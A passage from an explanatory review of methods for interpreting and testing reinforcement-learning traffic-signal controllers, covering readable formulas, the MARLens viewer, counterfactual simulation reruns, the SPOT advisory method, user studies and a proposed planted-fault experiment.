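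The averages partly reflect how badly some of the original controllers performed. In Manhattan, CoLight averaged 1,669 seconds and the formulas that imitated it averaged 608. But in more than half of all CoLight settings, the formula was slower than the network.

### Why a close copy can perform worse

The two EcoLight rows show that fidelity can be a poor guide to performance. EcoLight can only keep the current phase or move to the next one in a fixed order. In the first version, the formula has the same two options, while in the second it can pick any phase. The first version copies EcoLight more closely, but it made travel times 18% longer, while the second made them 23% shorter.

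The two fidelity figures are not strictly comparable, because a random guess would match the network half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four phases. Results within the first version don't have this problem. At one Hangzhou intersection, fidelity was 0.81 and average travel time fell from 206 to 183 seconds. On a grid of 12 intersections in Jinan, fidelity was slightly higher, at 0.84, but travel time doubled from 379 to 765 seconds.

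Xie and colleagues attribute the poor results to switching errors that accumulate. For example, at an intersection with four phases in a fixed order, the formula might switch from phase 1 to phase 2 when the network would have stayed in phase 1. The signal must then go through phases 3 and 4 before returning to phase 1. If each phase lasts at least 10 seconds, traffic for phase 1 waits at least 30 seconds. Its queue may then be longer than any in the network's records, so the formula must choose the next phases in a situation it was never fitted to. The wrong switch also changes when vehicles reach neighbouring intersections, which changes the queues there.

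More intersections mean more chances for a mistake. If errors were independent, a formula with a fidelity of 0.84 would match the network at all 12 Jinan intersections only about 12% of the time at a given decision. Xie and colleagues calculate fidelity on situations that the network reached while it controlled the signals, so it excludes mistakes the formula makes after the traffic has diverged from those situations.

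They also found a likely cause of the original errors. EcoLight weighs the traffic that has a green light against the traffic that has a red one. The formula scored the current and next phases separately, using only the traffic that each would serve. When Xie and colleagues gave the formula both amounts for each score, fidelity rose from 0.84 to 0.94, and travel time became 3% shorter than EcoLight's instead of 18% longer. One of the new formulas was:

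score for keeping = g / √(g + 1)

score for switching = r × log(1 + r) / (g + 1)

Here g is the number of vehicles with a green light and r is the number with a red light. When g is 4, keeping the current signal scores 1.8. Switching scores 1.3 when r is 4 and 2.3 when r is 6, so before any adjustments, the signal changes in the second case. The earlier formula matched 84% of the network's choices, but a user reading it would have missed this comparison.

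The trees in MARLens do not control the signals, so their errors cannot build up on the simulated roads. But errors can still build up when a user relies on a tree to predict an agent's behaviour over several minutes. Researchers could test this by letting the tree control the signals in place of the actor and comparing the resulting traffic. If queues soon differ widely, the tree has missed something important. Similar travel times would be weaker evidence that the tree follows the same rules as the network, since different rules can perform equally well.

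Xie and colleagues also tried searching for fidelity alone or performance alone, across 175 settings:

| What the search rewarded | Average fidelity | Average travel time compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only | 0.68 | 14% longer |
| Both | 0.64 | 8% shorter |
| Performance only | 0.55 | 13% shorter |

The formulas that performed best were thus the least accurate descriptions of the networks. PPL-TSC's usual search, which rewards both performance and accuracy, gives up some accuracy to produce a better controller.

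### Letting the readable rule control the signals

Fidelity no longer matters if the readable rule controls the signals itself. PPL-TSC still uses a neural network to guide its search, but other methods don't use one. π-Light, from 2024, searches for short control programs, and Saulières classes it as a policy that is understandable in itself. *SymLight* builds short formulas one symbol at a time, tests the finished ones in a traffic simulator, and focuses its search on beginnings that have led to short average travel times.

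One formula that SymLight found for a Hangzhou intersection gives each traffic movement this priority:

priority = LI × DI²

LI is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. DI is the share of all vehicles at the intersection that are close enough to cross during one green light. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements in each phase and picks the phase with the highest total.

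Suppose one west–east lane has 40% of the vehicles close to the signal and an LI value of 0.3, while the other has 10% and an LI value of 0.1. The west–east total is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.049. Two north–south lanes each have 25% and an LI value of 0.2, so their total is 2 × 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.025. The west–east phase gets the green although each direction has half of the vehicles, because squaring DI favours a single crowded lane.

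These methods did well in SymLight's experiments. Average travel times, in seconds, were:

| Controller | Hangzhou, first intersection | Hangzhou, second intersection | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 121 | 139 | 588 |
| MPLight (neural network) | 120 | 123 | 578 |
| π-Light | 92 | 119 | 446 |
| SymLight | 90 | 119 | 410 |

Readable controllers did not win everywhere, however. In Manhattan, π-Light averaged 205 seconds and MPLight 196.

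An engineer can also find possible faults by reading the SymLight formula. It doesn't include waiting time, so a single car on a quiet road may wait for as long as another phase has a busy lane. One of the formulas that Xie and colleagues found includes accumulated waiting time, and an engineer could choose it for that reason. The SymLight formula also leaves out the number of vehicles on the outgoing lane, so it could send traffic towards a road that is already full. The search would have done little to penalise this fault, because its training network had only one intersection and therefore no downstream signal where queues could form.

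A readable rule does not ensure that a controller meets legal and safety requirements. Chen and colleagues note that signal standards and guidelines cover minimum green times and clearance intervals, among other things. In the SymLight experiments, the 20-second minimum per phase and the 3 seconds of all-red came from the experimental settings, not from the formula. PPL-TSC automatically tests formulas on recorded and artificially extreme traffic, but Xie and colleagues warn that a formula that passes may still behave badly in other situations or on other roads.

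## Replaying the simulation and trying other signal choices

MARLens plays back the recorded simulation, so a user who finds an odd rule in a tree can look at the traffic the rule applied to. The replay shows the vehicles and signals on a map of the road network. The user can pause it, restart it, or slow it to a tenth of normal speed.

Such a recording contains little besides what appears on the screen. CityFlow is one of the simulators that the interviewed experts used, and its *Quick Start* guide describes a replay file as the vehicle positions and traffic lights at each step. The player described in CityFlow's *Replay* can step backwards and forwards through this file and chart chosen measures alongside the traffic, but it does not calculate how vehicles move. Every position after a decision follows from the phase that the agent chose, so the file cannot show what another phase would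 have done.

Watching a replay can suggest a cause. In episode 17, the expert concluded from the replay that north–south vehicles inside the intersections were blocking west–east traffic. This is very plausible, but testing it would require rerunning the same minutes without those vehicles.

Researchers often leave out this second step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on such maps, and only 3 came with additional or more direct evidence. One popular claim was that agents playing Breakout, a game where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at gaps in the wall. A saliency map did highlight a gap, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the gap to the other side, the highlighting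 did not move with it as it should have if the claim were true.

### The vehicles stranded at B1

The expert who found episode 17 also explored the test episode. While new traffic was travelling only north–south, a few vehicles remained on a west–east road. The expert first assumed they were left over from the previous stage and would soon leave, but after checking each intersection found them stuck on A1B1, the road from A1 into B1.

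The expert then selected the moment when B1 changed phase. Chords from A1 and B0 suggested that these neighbours had influenced B1. The tree imitating B1's critic tested A2A1, a busy north–south road into A1, and two west–east roads, C0B0 and C1B1. It did not test A1B1, and the critic scored B1's action highly. The actor's tree tested only C1B1, which was empty. The expert concluded that agents give more weight to the main traffic flows and may neglect other vehicles, which could cause unreasonable waits on a real street.

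The replay is good evidence that the vehicles were stuck, although Zhang and colleagues do not report how many there were or how long they waited. The trees are much weaker evidence that the networks did not respond to them. If two queues usually rise and fall together, a tree can leave one out even if the network uses both. The queues on A1B1 and C1B1 probably do, because both roads bring west–east traffic into B1. The stranded vehicles were an exception, since one road was empty while the other was occupied.

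The moment the expert chose also limits the explanation. If B1 had just switched to north–south, the vehicles may still have been moving towards the light. The queue on A1B1 would then have been zero, and because the actor receives only queue lengths, the vehicles could not have affected its choice. The vehicles stayed stuck because B1 kept north–south green at later decisions, so those decisions need explaining too.

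The vehicles may have been missing from the queue count. Zhang and colleagues describe them as stuck on A1B1 but also as stuck in B1's intersection. CityFlow counts waiting vehicles on each lane, and a vehicle that has crossed the stop line has left its approach lane. If MARLens counted queues this way and the vehicles were past the line, they affected neither the actor's observation nor its reward. A user could check this by looking up A1B1's queue in the log.

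### Would releasing them have improved the reward?

Suppose the log shows two vehicles queued on A1B1. The reward may be badly designed, so that the agent earns more reward by leaving them there. Or releasing them may earn more, but the agent has not learned to do it. More training could fix the second problem, but in the first case it would only reinforce the behaviour.

B1 loses 2 points at every decision while the two vehicles wait. To release them, it has to switch to west–east for one decision and then back. At 1,800 vehicles per hour, about 5 north–south vehicles arrive during the 10 seconds of red, and another one or two during the 3 seconds of all-red on the way back. The number of points B1 loses to this queue depends on how quickly it clears. The calculation below compares a road that can pass 3,600 vehicles per hour on green with one that can pass only 1,900, assuming no north–south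 queue beforehand.

| Points lost | Road with capacity of 3,600 | Road with capacity of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to switch to west–east | 7 | 7 |
| Decision to switch back | 5 | 8 |
| Later decisions, until the queue clears | 0 | 68 |
| Total for releasing the vehicles | 12 | 84 (after rounding) |
| Total for leaving them for 400 seconds | 80 | 80 |

On the first road, B1 should release the vehicles if they would otherwise wait more than a minute. Leaving them for a whole stage would be a sign of incomplete learning. On the second road, the north–south queue takes about four minutes to clear, and B1 loses slightly less by leaving the vehicles where they are. Discounting widens the gap because the queue caused by releasing them comes early. With γ = 0.95, B1 loses about 60 points by releasing them and about 35 by leaving them. If B1 left vehicles waiting on this road, the problem would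 be in the reward.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the capacity of their roads, so either cause could explain the stranded vehicles. But developers could do this type of calculation before training a network. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers a broader set of checks. It applies eight simple tests to the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving cars and finds several common patterns of bad design.

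### Waiting times and time limits

The expert suggested adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long each phase can last. If waiting time were added to the reward, B1's actor would also need waiting times in its observation. It receives the same queue length whether two vehicles have just stopped or have been there for five minutes, so it could not otherwise learn to treat these cases differently.

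A time limit avoids this problem, and ordinary actuated signals already have one. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) 2008 signal timing manual, a maximum green limits the delay to other traffic. The timer starts when a detector registers a vehicle waiting for a conflicting phase. The manual's example values are 40 to 60 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less. One detected vehicle on A1B1 would therefore end a north–south green within about a minute.

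Developers can also train agents to respect such limits. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, penalise agents for keeping a light green too long, or for skipping a phase or a light too many times in a row. The size of the penalty changes during training depending on how often the agents break the limits. This keeps violations low on average, but an agent could still occasionally hold a light green for a very long time, which a fixed timer would prevent.

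Only the limit on green time would have helped the vehicles at B1. Satheesh and Powell count a phase as skipped when the signal changes from one phase to another and leaves out a third phase. B1 has only two phases, so by this definition it could keep the same green for the whole episode without skipping any.

### Rerunning a moment with one change

A replay can only suggest explanations, but a user can test them in a simulator. The user saves the complete state of the simulation at a chosen moment, runs it forward unchanged, then restores the state and runs it again with one change. CityFlow has commands for saving and restoring a state. SUMO, another simulator, has similar functions and can also remove selected vehicles from a saved state or add new ones, according to its *SaveAndLoad* page.

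Several experiments would help to explain the vehicles stranded at B1:

| Change | What the result could show |
|---|---|
| Vary the A1B1 queue in the actor's input and keep the other queues fixed | If the phase probabilities never change, the actor ignores this queue in that situation |
| Delay B1's switch to north–south by 10 or 20 seconds | If the vehicles get through, they were stranded because B1 switched too early |
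| Make B1 give one west–east green, then let its actor take over again | If B1 collects more reward than in the original run, it missed a better choice |
| Continue training with the same reward | If B1 starts to release such vehicles, its training was incomplete |
| Add waiting time to the observation, then train some agents with the old reward and others with waiting time in the reward too | If only agents with the new reward release the vehicles, the old reward was probably at fault |

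The third experiment is the most direct test of whether the problem is poor reward design or incomplete learning, because it compares both options under the agent's own reward. It should run long enough for the north–south queue to clear. On the road with little spare capacity, a one-minute comparison would miss most of the delay caused by releasing the vehicles.

The two runs must also use the same random numbers. By default, SUMO does not save the state of its random number generators, so a restored simulation can differ from the original even if the user changes nothing. An option saves this state, but the internal state of some driver behaviour models is still lost. A sensible first step is therefore to restore the simulation without changes and check that the traffic matches the recording.

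Agents that choose phases at random according to their probabilities need the same care. *CounterPlay* (2026), which tests alternative behaviour for simulated drivers, uses the same random numbers in every run from a given starting point. In signal control, a draw of 0.3 would select west–east green whether an actor gives it a probability of 0.5 or 0.6, while a draw of 0.55 would select it only at 0.6. The runs can then differ only because the change has affected the agents' probabilities.

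In CounterPlay, the other drivers react to what happens in each run. For traffic signals, a researcher could instead make the neighbouring agents repeat their recorded phases, which would isolate the direct effect of B1's choice on traffic. Letting the neighbours react better shows what would happen in operation, because A1 and B0 would respond to changes in their own queues.

A change can also alter more than the user intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. If the stranded vehicles were inside the intersection, removing them would shorten a queue but also clear the path for other traffic. The user could not tell from the result which effect mattered.

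Language models can now choose such experiments. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a language model uses a driving simulator to test what would happen if a vehicle were absent or acted differently. In one example, a car changed lanes as another vehicle merged. In one rerun, the car stayed in its lane and had to slow down significantly. In another, the second vehicle did not merge, and the car drove on smoothly without changing lanes. These runs are good evidence that the merge caused the lane change, but two experiments don't justify one model's claim that the car changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid the other vehicle.

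### How SPOT compares possible futures

Gozlan and Goldman's method for advising operators, SPOT, applies the same idea to a signal agent's next few decisions.

1. **Sample actions.** Starting from the current traffic, SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's policy. A phase with a probability of 0.7 should appear about 70 times.
2. **Simulate the results.** SPOT runs the simulator for one step with each different phase that appeared in the sample.
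3. **Build a tree.** It repeats both steps from every resulting situation, down to a depth of three decisions.
4. **Pick two paths.** The main path follows the most frequently sampled phase at each decision. The alternative path begins with the second most common phase and then also follows the most common ones.
5. **Describe the trends.** SPOT checks whether rewards, critic scores, queues and other measures rise or fall along each path. It ignores trends that are weak or unclear.
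6. **Give advice.** Each remaining trend counts for or against the agent's choice. A high total produces the advice TRUST, a middling one WATCH, and a strongly negative one INTERVENE. A short text names the main reasons and, for INTERVENE, the better phase.

The fifth step counts a change as flat if it is less than 20% of the absolute value of the critic's starting score, small if it is between 20% and 60%, and large if it is above 60%. Gozlan and Goldman describe the same thresholds for every measure, which seems to be a flaw because the measures have different units. With a starting score of −50, for example, the thresholds are 10 and 30. The agent's confidence in its choice is a probability and cannot change by more than 1, so it would always count as flat. If the starting score were close to zero, tiny changes in any measure would count as large. Separate thresholds for each measure would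 be more reliable.

SPOT can also miss the alternative that an operator most needs to see. If an agent gives one phase a probability of 0.999, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 samples will contain only that phase. Agents A1 and B1 in episode 17 never changed phase, and if an agent gave a bad phase such a high probability, SPOT would rarely show an alternative. Simulating every available phase at least once for the first decision would solve this with little extra computation.

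### A blockage beyond the sensors

Gozlan and Goldman demonstrated SPOT on a single four-way intersection in SUMO. The agent chose among four phases every 5 seconds, and its reward was based on changes in vehicles' total waiting time. At second 600, they blocked the northbound lane with a stationary vehicle for 10 minutes. The sensors covered only the area near the stop line, so the queue behind the blockage was out of range and the agent's input continued to show light traffic.

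At second 610, the agent strongly favoured keeping its current phase. SPOT advised INTERVENE because the simulated alternative led to less waiting. At second 860, with the blockage still in place, it advised TRUST. Gozlan and Goldman also calculated SHAP values for the decision at second 610, but these could not show what would happen next. The comparison is useful but not surprising, since SHAP is not meant to predict traffic and the inputs did not include the hidden queue.

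SPOT can predict the effects of the blockage only if the simulator contains it. In the demonstration, the possible futures branched off from a simulation that already included the stationary vehicle. An operator's simulator would have to get its data on street conditions from detectors or cameras. If they also missed the stopped vehicle, SPOT would simulate an open lane.

The demonstration also does not show that the blockage caused the advice. The blockage began only 10 seconds before the first example, and three decisions cover only 15 seconds of future traffic. SPOT might have advised INTERVENE even on a clear road. Gozlan and Goldman show two selected decisions, so readers cannot tell how often the advice was right. A better test would run the whole episode with and without the blockage, compare how often each piece of advice appeared, and measure waiting times when a simulated operator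 followed the advice.

They did not run a user study either, although they plan to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), by other researchers, reports two user studies of a related method, which shows the outcome of an action the agent did not take. The studies had 115 and 49 participants after exclusions.

### Too many futures for a network of agents

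For one intersection with four phases, a tree of depth three needs at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated steps. The four agents in the MARLens network have 16 possible combinations of phases at every decision, so a full tree would need

16 + 16² + 16³ = 4,368 simulated steps.

Each step lasts 10 seconds and requires a new decision, so examining one decision this way takes about 12 hours of simulated traffic.

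Sampling reduces the work but leaves out unlikely combinations. Suppose each of the four agents gives its preferred phase a probability of 0.9. All four choose their preferred phases about 66% of the time and the other phase only once in 10,000 times. A sample of 100 would almost certainly miss this last combination, even if it were the best way to clear a queue.

An operator interested in one agent could vary only that agent's phase and let the others follow their most likely choices. The tree would then need 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 steps. This would be enough to test whether B1 should release the stranded vehicles, but not whether B1 and A1 should change their signals together.

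### Stepping through planned signals

*Traffic Signal Plans Explorer* (Doria, Percassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar viewer for signals that do not use a learned policy. A planning program calculates the signal timings in advance from a description of the roads and expected traffic. The description is written in PDDL+, a language for planning problems that involve continuous change. The viewer takes the finished plan and a record of its simulated effects as input.

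Its web page draws intersections as dots and roads as lines that turn from green to red as they fill. Tables list the current signal settings and the number of vehicles on each road. Users can play the plan automatically, step forwards and backwards, or jump to a particular step. Like the MARLens replay, the viewer shows one sequence of events. Users cannot yet change the plan in the viewer, but Doria and colleagues intend to add this feature.

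A planned signal is easier to explain in one respect, because its timings are written down before any traffic arrives. An engineer can read how long B1 would stay green for north–south traffic without inferring a rule from a neural network. The engineer may still want to know why the planner chose that timing, but the viewer does not show which alternatives the planner rejected.

The web page colours each road by how full it is, so two stranded vehicles on a long road would barely change its colour. A second part of the tool displays the plan in SUMO, where individual vehicles are visible. But it adds vehicles and moves them between roads at the rates given in the planning problem, to keep the display consistent with the plan. If the left-turn rate in the planning problem were too high, the SUMO display would contain the same mistake. To test the plan, an engineer would have to run its timings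 in a simulation with independently measured traffic.

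## How the tools have been tested with people

A correct replay or an accurate decision tree is of little use if the user misreads it or misses the fault. Researchers therefore also test visual tools with users, and the results depend heavily on the tasks they assign.

Zhang and colleagues first gave MARLens to the six experts whose interviews had shaped its requirements. After a short tutorial, each expert explored the system for about an hour and then gave a half-hour interview. Three of them produced the case studies, including the discovery of episode 17.

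All six experts found MARLens useful. One said the thresholds in the decision trees could help researchers design rewards that change with traffic conditions. The experts also had criticisms. One wanted the small symbols in the state map to look like real intersections and the replay to show rewards. Another asked for mixed vehicle types and traffic rules, which affect how real traffic moves.

This approval is weak evidence that MARLens would suit other users. Zhang and colleagues had repeatedly revised it in response to feedback from the same experts, who could ask for changes to whatever confused them.

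A second study used newcomers. Zhang and colleagues give their number as 12 in one place and 10 in another. Ten is more likely, because the details add up to it: seven men and three women, of whom nine were master's students in traffic engineering and one was a doctoral student. They watched a 20-minute demonstration, tried the system, and could ask for help. They then had three tasks:

1. Describe how training progressed and judge the model's performance.
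2. Describe the agents' behaviour in the last episode and the relationships among them.
3. Choose one moment and explain the decision made there.

Afterwards, the participants rated statements about MARLens from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and every statement averaged above 5.7. Some asked for a summary of each cluster in the state map, more typical traffic scenarios, and more options to customise the system.

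### What the ratings measure

The ratings show that students found MARLens easy to follow and felt they had learned something from it, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the students' descriptions were correct. The third task would have been hard to mark because nobody had established the true reason for each decision. A student could have wrongly attributed A0's choice of west–east to A1's current phase, which A0's actor never receives, and still have given the system a 7. The developers also ran the sessions face to face, which may have discouraged low ratings.

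In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that users' ratings of an explanation measure their opinions but not whether it works. They recommend measuring what users can do with the explanation, for example by asking them to predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently.

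People can answer many of these test questions correctly without understanding the signal agent. With two phases, random guessing predicts half of its choices, and always answering "no change" works even better if the agent rarely switches. The explanation also mustn't include the answer, so a researcher testing MARLens would have to hide the pie chart of phase probabilities.

### Charts and a replay as a baseline

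Zhang and colleagues did not compare MARLens with another tool. They say that, to their knowledge, no directly comparable system exists, because CityFlow and SUMO are mainly frameworks for programming and simulation.

This explains why Zhang and colleagues had no rival product to test. They could still have made a useful comparison by giving half the students the same three tasks with only the charts, logs and simulator that the experts already used.

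The MARLens study could also have included a version of the tool with only the ranking table, the phase bands and the replay, which might have been enough to find the fault in episode 17. Comparing it with the full system would show whether the Shapley values and decision trees help users or just give them more to read.

MARLens is typical of its field in this respect. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, by Subramonyam and Hullman, examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including several for reinforcement learning. Every paper used some form of case study, but only eight measured how well users performed. In several, the same few experts helped design the tool and evaluate it.

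Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help at least once, but not that it helps on average or more than the user's normal methods. They also found that only 19 of the papers described or measured what happened after someone acted on an insight. Similarly, an expert in the MARLens study proposed adding waiting time to the reward, but Zhang and colleagues do not report retraining the agents to see whether fewer vehicles got stuck.

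Subramonyam and Hullman accept that small studies can be reasonable when researchers are exploring new designs, but they object to drawing general conclusions from them. By that standard, the MARLens studies are a fair first test of a prototype. They don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the tool "significantly enhances" users' ability to explore such models.

### PolicyExplainer against written explanations

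PolicyExplainer, the single-agent tool that influenced the MARLens trees, had a stronger test. Users can ask why the agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it generally takes a given action. The system finds the answers in a decision tree and draws them as diagrams.

In *Why?* (2022), Mishra, Soni and colleagues compared these diagrams with written answers from an earlier method. No ready-made tool was available for the comparison, so they downloaded that method's code and built a simple interface for it. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both tools to study a simulated taxi. Each student stopped a timer when they felt that the explanation made sense.

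| Question | Average time with diagrams (seconds) | Average time with text (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not another action? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When does the agent take this action? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The times for the text leave out trials in which students gave up, so students probably did worse with the text than the table suggests. They also rated the diagrams much higher, and on ease of understanding and mental effort, every rating of the diagrams was better than every rating of the text.

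Students correctly interpreted every explanation they finished, so the two tools did not differ in accuracy. The students only had to say what an explanation meant, not predict what the taxi would do next. Those two tasks differed little in this study because the tree matched the taxi's policy in at least 99% of situations. How closely the MARLens trees match the actor's policy is unknown, so a user could read a tree correctly and still be wrong about the actor.

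In another part of the study, Mishra and colleagues came close to planting a fault. They trained a robot to carry one box at a time although it had room for two, and did not tell the students. All ten students found this example the most interesting, and Mishra and colleagues say the explanations helped the students understand it. But the students had only PolicyExplainer for this part, and Mishra and colleagues do not report how many worked out the one-box rule.

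Three HIV researchers also tried the system on simulated drug recommendations. They interpreted its explanations correctly, but a visualisation expert operated the interface for them, so the sessions did not test whether they could use it alone.

### After-Action Review for AI

Researchers at Oregon State University tested whether people find more faults if they follow a set procedure. They adapted the After-Action Review, which the US Army developed for discussing soldiers' decisions after an exercise. In their version for AI, a reviewer considers what should happen at a decision, describes what happened, explains why, and records what to learn from it.

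*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course on AI. They watched an agent lose a game built on StarCraft II, then examined a diagram of the moves it had considered and the futures it had predicted. The diagram contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted two new soldiers of a certain type, although the only building that made them could produce one per round.

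Both groups saw the same diagram, but only one followed the review procedure.

| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a bug) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Recall and precision include partial credit, such as for marking the right place but describing the bug incorrectly. The review group did better on both, so its members were not just reporting everything they saw. Their average recall was about three times as high. Khanna and colleagues say that the group was almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but this figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities.

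This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it cannot show which part helped. The review group answered extra questions, had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. They also spent more time on the task.

The low scores matter as much as the difference between the groups. People using the review still missed more than three quarters of the bugs, even though Khanna and colleagues had chosen the decisions for them, cut the diagram down to a part that contained every bug, and exaggerated some bugs that were hard to notice. A MARLens user would first have to find the right decision among thousands. The two-hour sessions probably contributed to the low scores, as Khanna and colleagues acknowledge.

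In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues address that problem with a visual tool that applies the review at three levels. The user looks for turning points on a timeline of the whole game, reviews one decision with a replay, and then examines the agent's predictions. MARLens has views at similar levels but no questions to guide the user through them.

Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imagined user, Jane, who notices that the agent gave one move a 98.7% chance of winning and a nearly identical move a 0.5% chance. The example shows clearly how the tool works, but not how often a real user would notice the same thing.

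### Studies of prediction and fault-finding in 2025

Later experiments measured performance more directly. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's path and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were at least four times higher with explanations from the paper's method than with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds. They did not differ significantly from the odds with explanations written by human experts.

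These results show that a good explanation can help people predict an agent's behavior more accurately. However, the explanations were short texts about one agent, so the results are only weak evidence on whether a chord diagram would help someone predict what four traffic signals will do.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested fault-finding with an interactive tool. Users specify how a video clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the tool searches a library of recordings for matches. A signal engineer could search the same way for every clip in which a vehicle is waiting on A1B1 at the start and is still there a minute later.

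In the fault-finding study, participants tried to find what triggered a planted change in an agent's behaviour. Those with ASQ-IT did better than those who watched a fixed selection of clips. But only 13 students took part, eight with ASQ-IT and five with the fixed clips, so one or two unusually able people could have changed the result.

### Trusting an explanation too much

An explanation can also make people more confident in a wrong conclusion. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools, one of them SHAP, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

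The expert who took the colours of the Shapley bars in MARLens as a sign of cooperation probably made this kind of mistake. They had more than ten years' experience, so expertise alone does not prevent it.

Mishra and colleagues treat greater trust as a success when they report that PolicyExplainer gained more trust than text. This is risky because trust should fall when the agent or the explanation is wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has a more careful design, with trust, satisfaction, mental effort and accuracy in recognising the causes of failures as separate outcomes.

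Interactive tools may reduce the danger. Amitai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that interaction and exploration make people less likely to rely too much on AI, and they saw ASQ-IT users form their own hypotheses, test them and reject some. Linked views could help in the same way, but the MARLens expert misread the bars even with linked views. Users probably need a reason to look for evidence against their first idea, and a review form could give them one.

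### A planted-fault experiment for traffic signals

Researchers could test MARLens by adding known faults to some of its agents and asking people to find them. The four-intersection network would be suitable because its traffic is simple enough that they could verify each answer.

| Fault | How to plant it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dead detector | Always give B1's actor a queue of zero for A1B1 | B1 ignores vehicles on A1B1 |
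| Swapped detectors | Exchange the west–east and north–south queues in B0's input | B0 responds to the wrong direction |
| Excessive penalty | Retrain A0 with a switching penalty of 20 instead of 2 | A0 avoids switching because it costs too much reward |
| Hidden trigger | Train A1's actor to choose west–east whenever both directions have more than eight vehicles queued | A1 neglects north–south traffic, but only when both directions are busy |

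Each participant would examine six recorded runs in random order, four with one fault each and two with none. The researchers should first run each faulty network beside a fault-free one, with identical traffic, to confirm that the fault changes the signals. A pilot study would also help set the difficulty. Khanna and colleagues exaggerated some bugs because pilot participants rarely found them. A fault that everyone finds is also a problem, because it can't be used to compare tools.

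A study with four groups would separate the effect of the tool from that of the procedure. Two groups would use the full MARLens system, one with a review form and one without. The other two would have performance charts, phase bands and the replay, and again only one would have the form. All groups should get the same amount of training and the same time limit.

Participants should be signal engineers and reinforcement learning researchers who did not help design MARLens. The experiment would need about 128 people, or 32 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two tools. The original study had only ten students, and recruiting enough signal engineers could be the hardest part.

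The main measures would be:

- **Recall.** Participants get one point for naming the faulty agent and another for the cause or the condition that triggers the fault.
- **Precision.** The researchers count how many reports are correct. The two sound runs show how often people report a fault that is not there.
- **Prediction.** Participants see new traffic and predict an agent's next phase, with its choice hidden. Half the questions should come from moments when the agent switched, so that always answering "no change" scores only 50%.
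- **Response to a change.** Participants say whether five more vehicles on a certain road would make the agent switch. The researchers check the answer by giving the actor the longer queue.
- **Confidence.** Participants say how sure they are of each answer, which shows whether a tool makes people more certain when they are wrong.

The researchers should record time and ratings too, but report them separately from accuracy.

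A fifth group could test for over-trust. Its members would use the full system without a review form, but the Shapley values and decision trees they saw would come from a different agent. They would be told this only afterwards. If they were as confident as people with the correct explanations but found fewer faults, they would be trusting the display without checking it. If they found just as many faults, the correct explanations were probably not helping the other group.

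## What inspection cannot show before deployment

Even finding every fault in a recorded episode checks the agents only in the traffic that episode contained, which in MARLens is a tiny part of what they could meet. If each of the four approaches to intersection A0 can hold up to 20 queued vehicles, A0's actor could receive 21⁴ = 194,481 different observations. One episode has 160 decisions, so it covers less than 0.1% of these observations, and all 50 training episodes together cover at most about 4%.

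Training adjusts a network only on observations that occur during training, so two networks that agree on every recorded decision can still choose different signal phases for observations missing from the record. Many of these observations would be rare on a real street, but the worst delays often come from rare situations.

Zhang and colleagues ran their test episode on the training traffic, so it does not fill this gap. A network that fits its training data so closely that it fails on anything else (an overfitted network) could also have passed.

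The recordings also contain no turning vehicles, crossing pedestrians, sensor failures or ambulances. On a real street, a driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can hold up everyone behind. Pedestrians need time to cross even when no vehicle is waiting to go the same way. An ambulance with priority over the signals may leave queues unlike any in the training traffic.

These omissions are common. Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all earlier studies had used very simplified signal plans. Chen and colleagues list the variety of road users as one of the four main obstacles to deployment, along with unreliable detectors, unreliable communication between intersections, and the need for controllers to be interpretable and comply with standards.

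### Controllers in unfamiliar traffic

Xie and colleagues measured how neural controllers perform in traffic they were not trained on. They trained the controllers on a simulated Manhattan network of 48 intersections, then tested them on the same roads with different departure times and on a network of 16 intersections in Los Angeles.

| Controller | Travel time, Manhattan | Cases no worse | Travel time, Los Angeles | Cases no worse |
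|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLight | 0.4% longer (± 7) | 50% | 52% longer (± 42) | 8% |
| FRAP | 0.1% longer (± 4) | 65% | 21% longer (± 38) | 24% |
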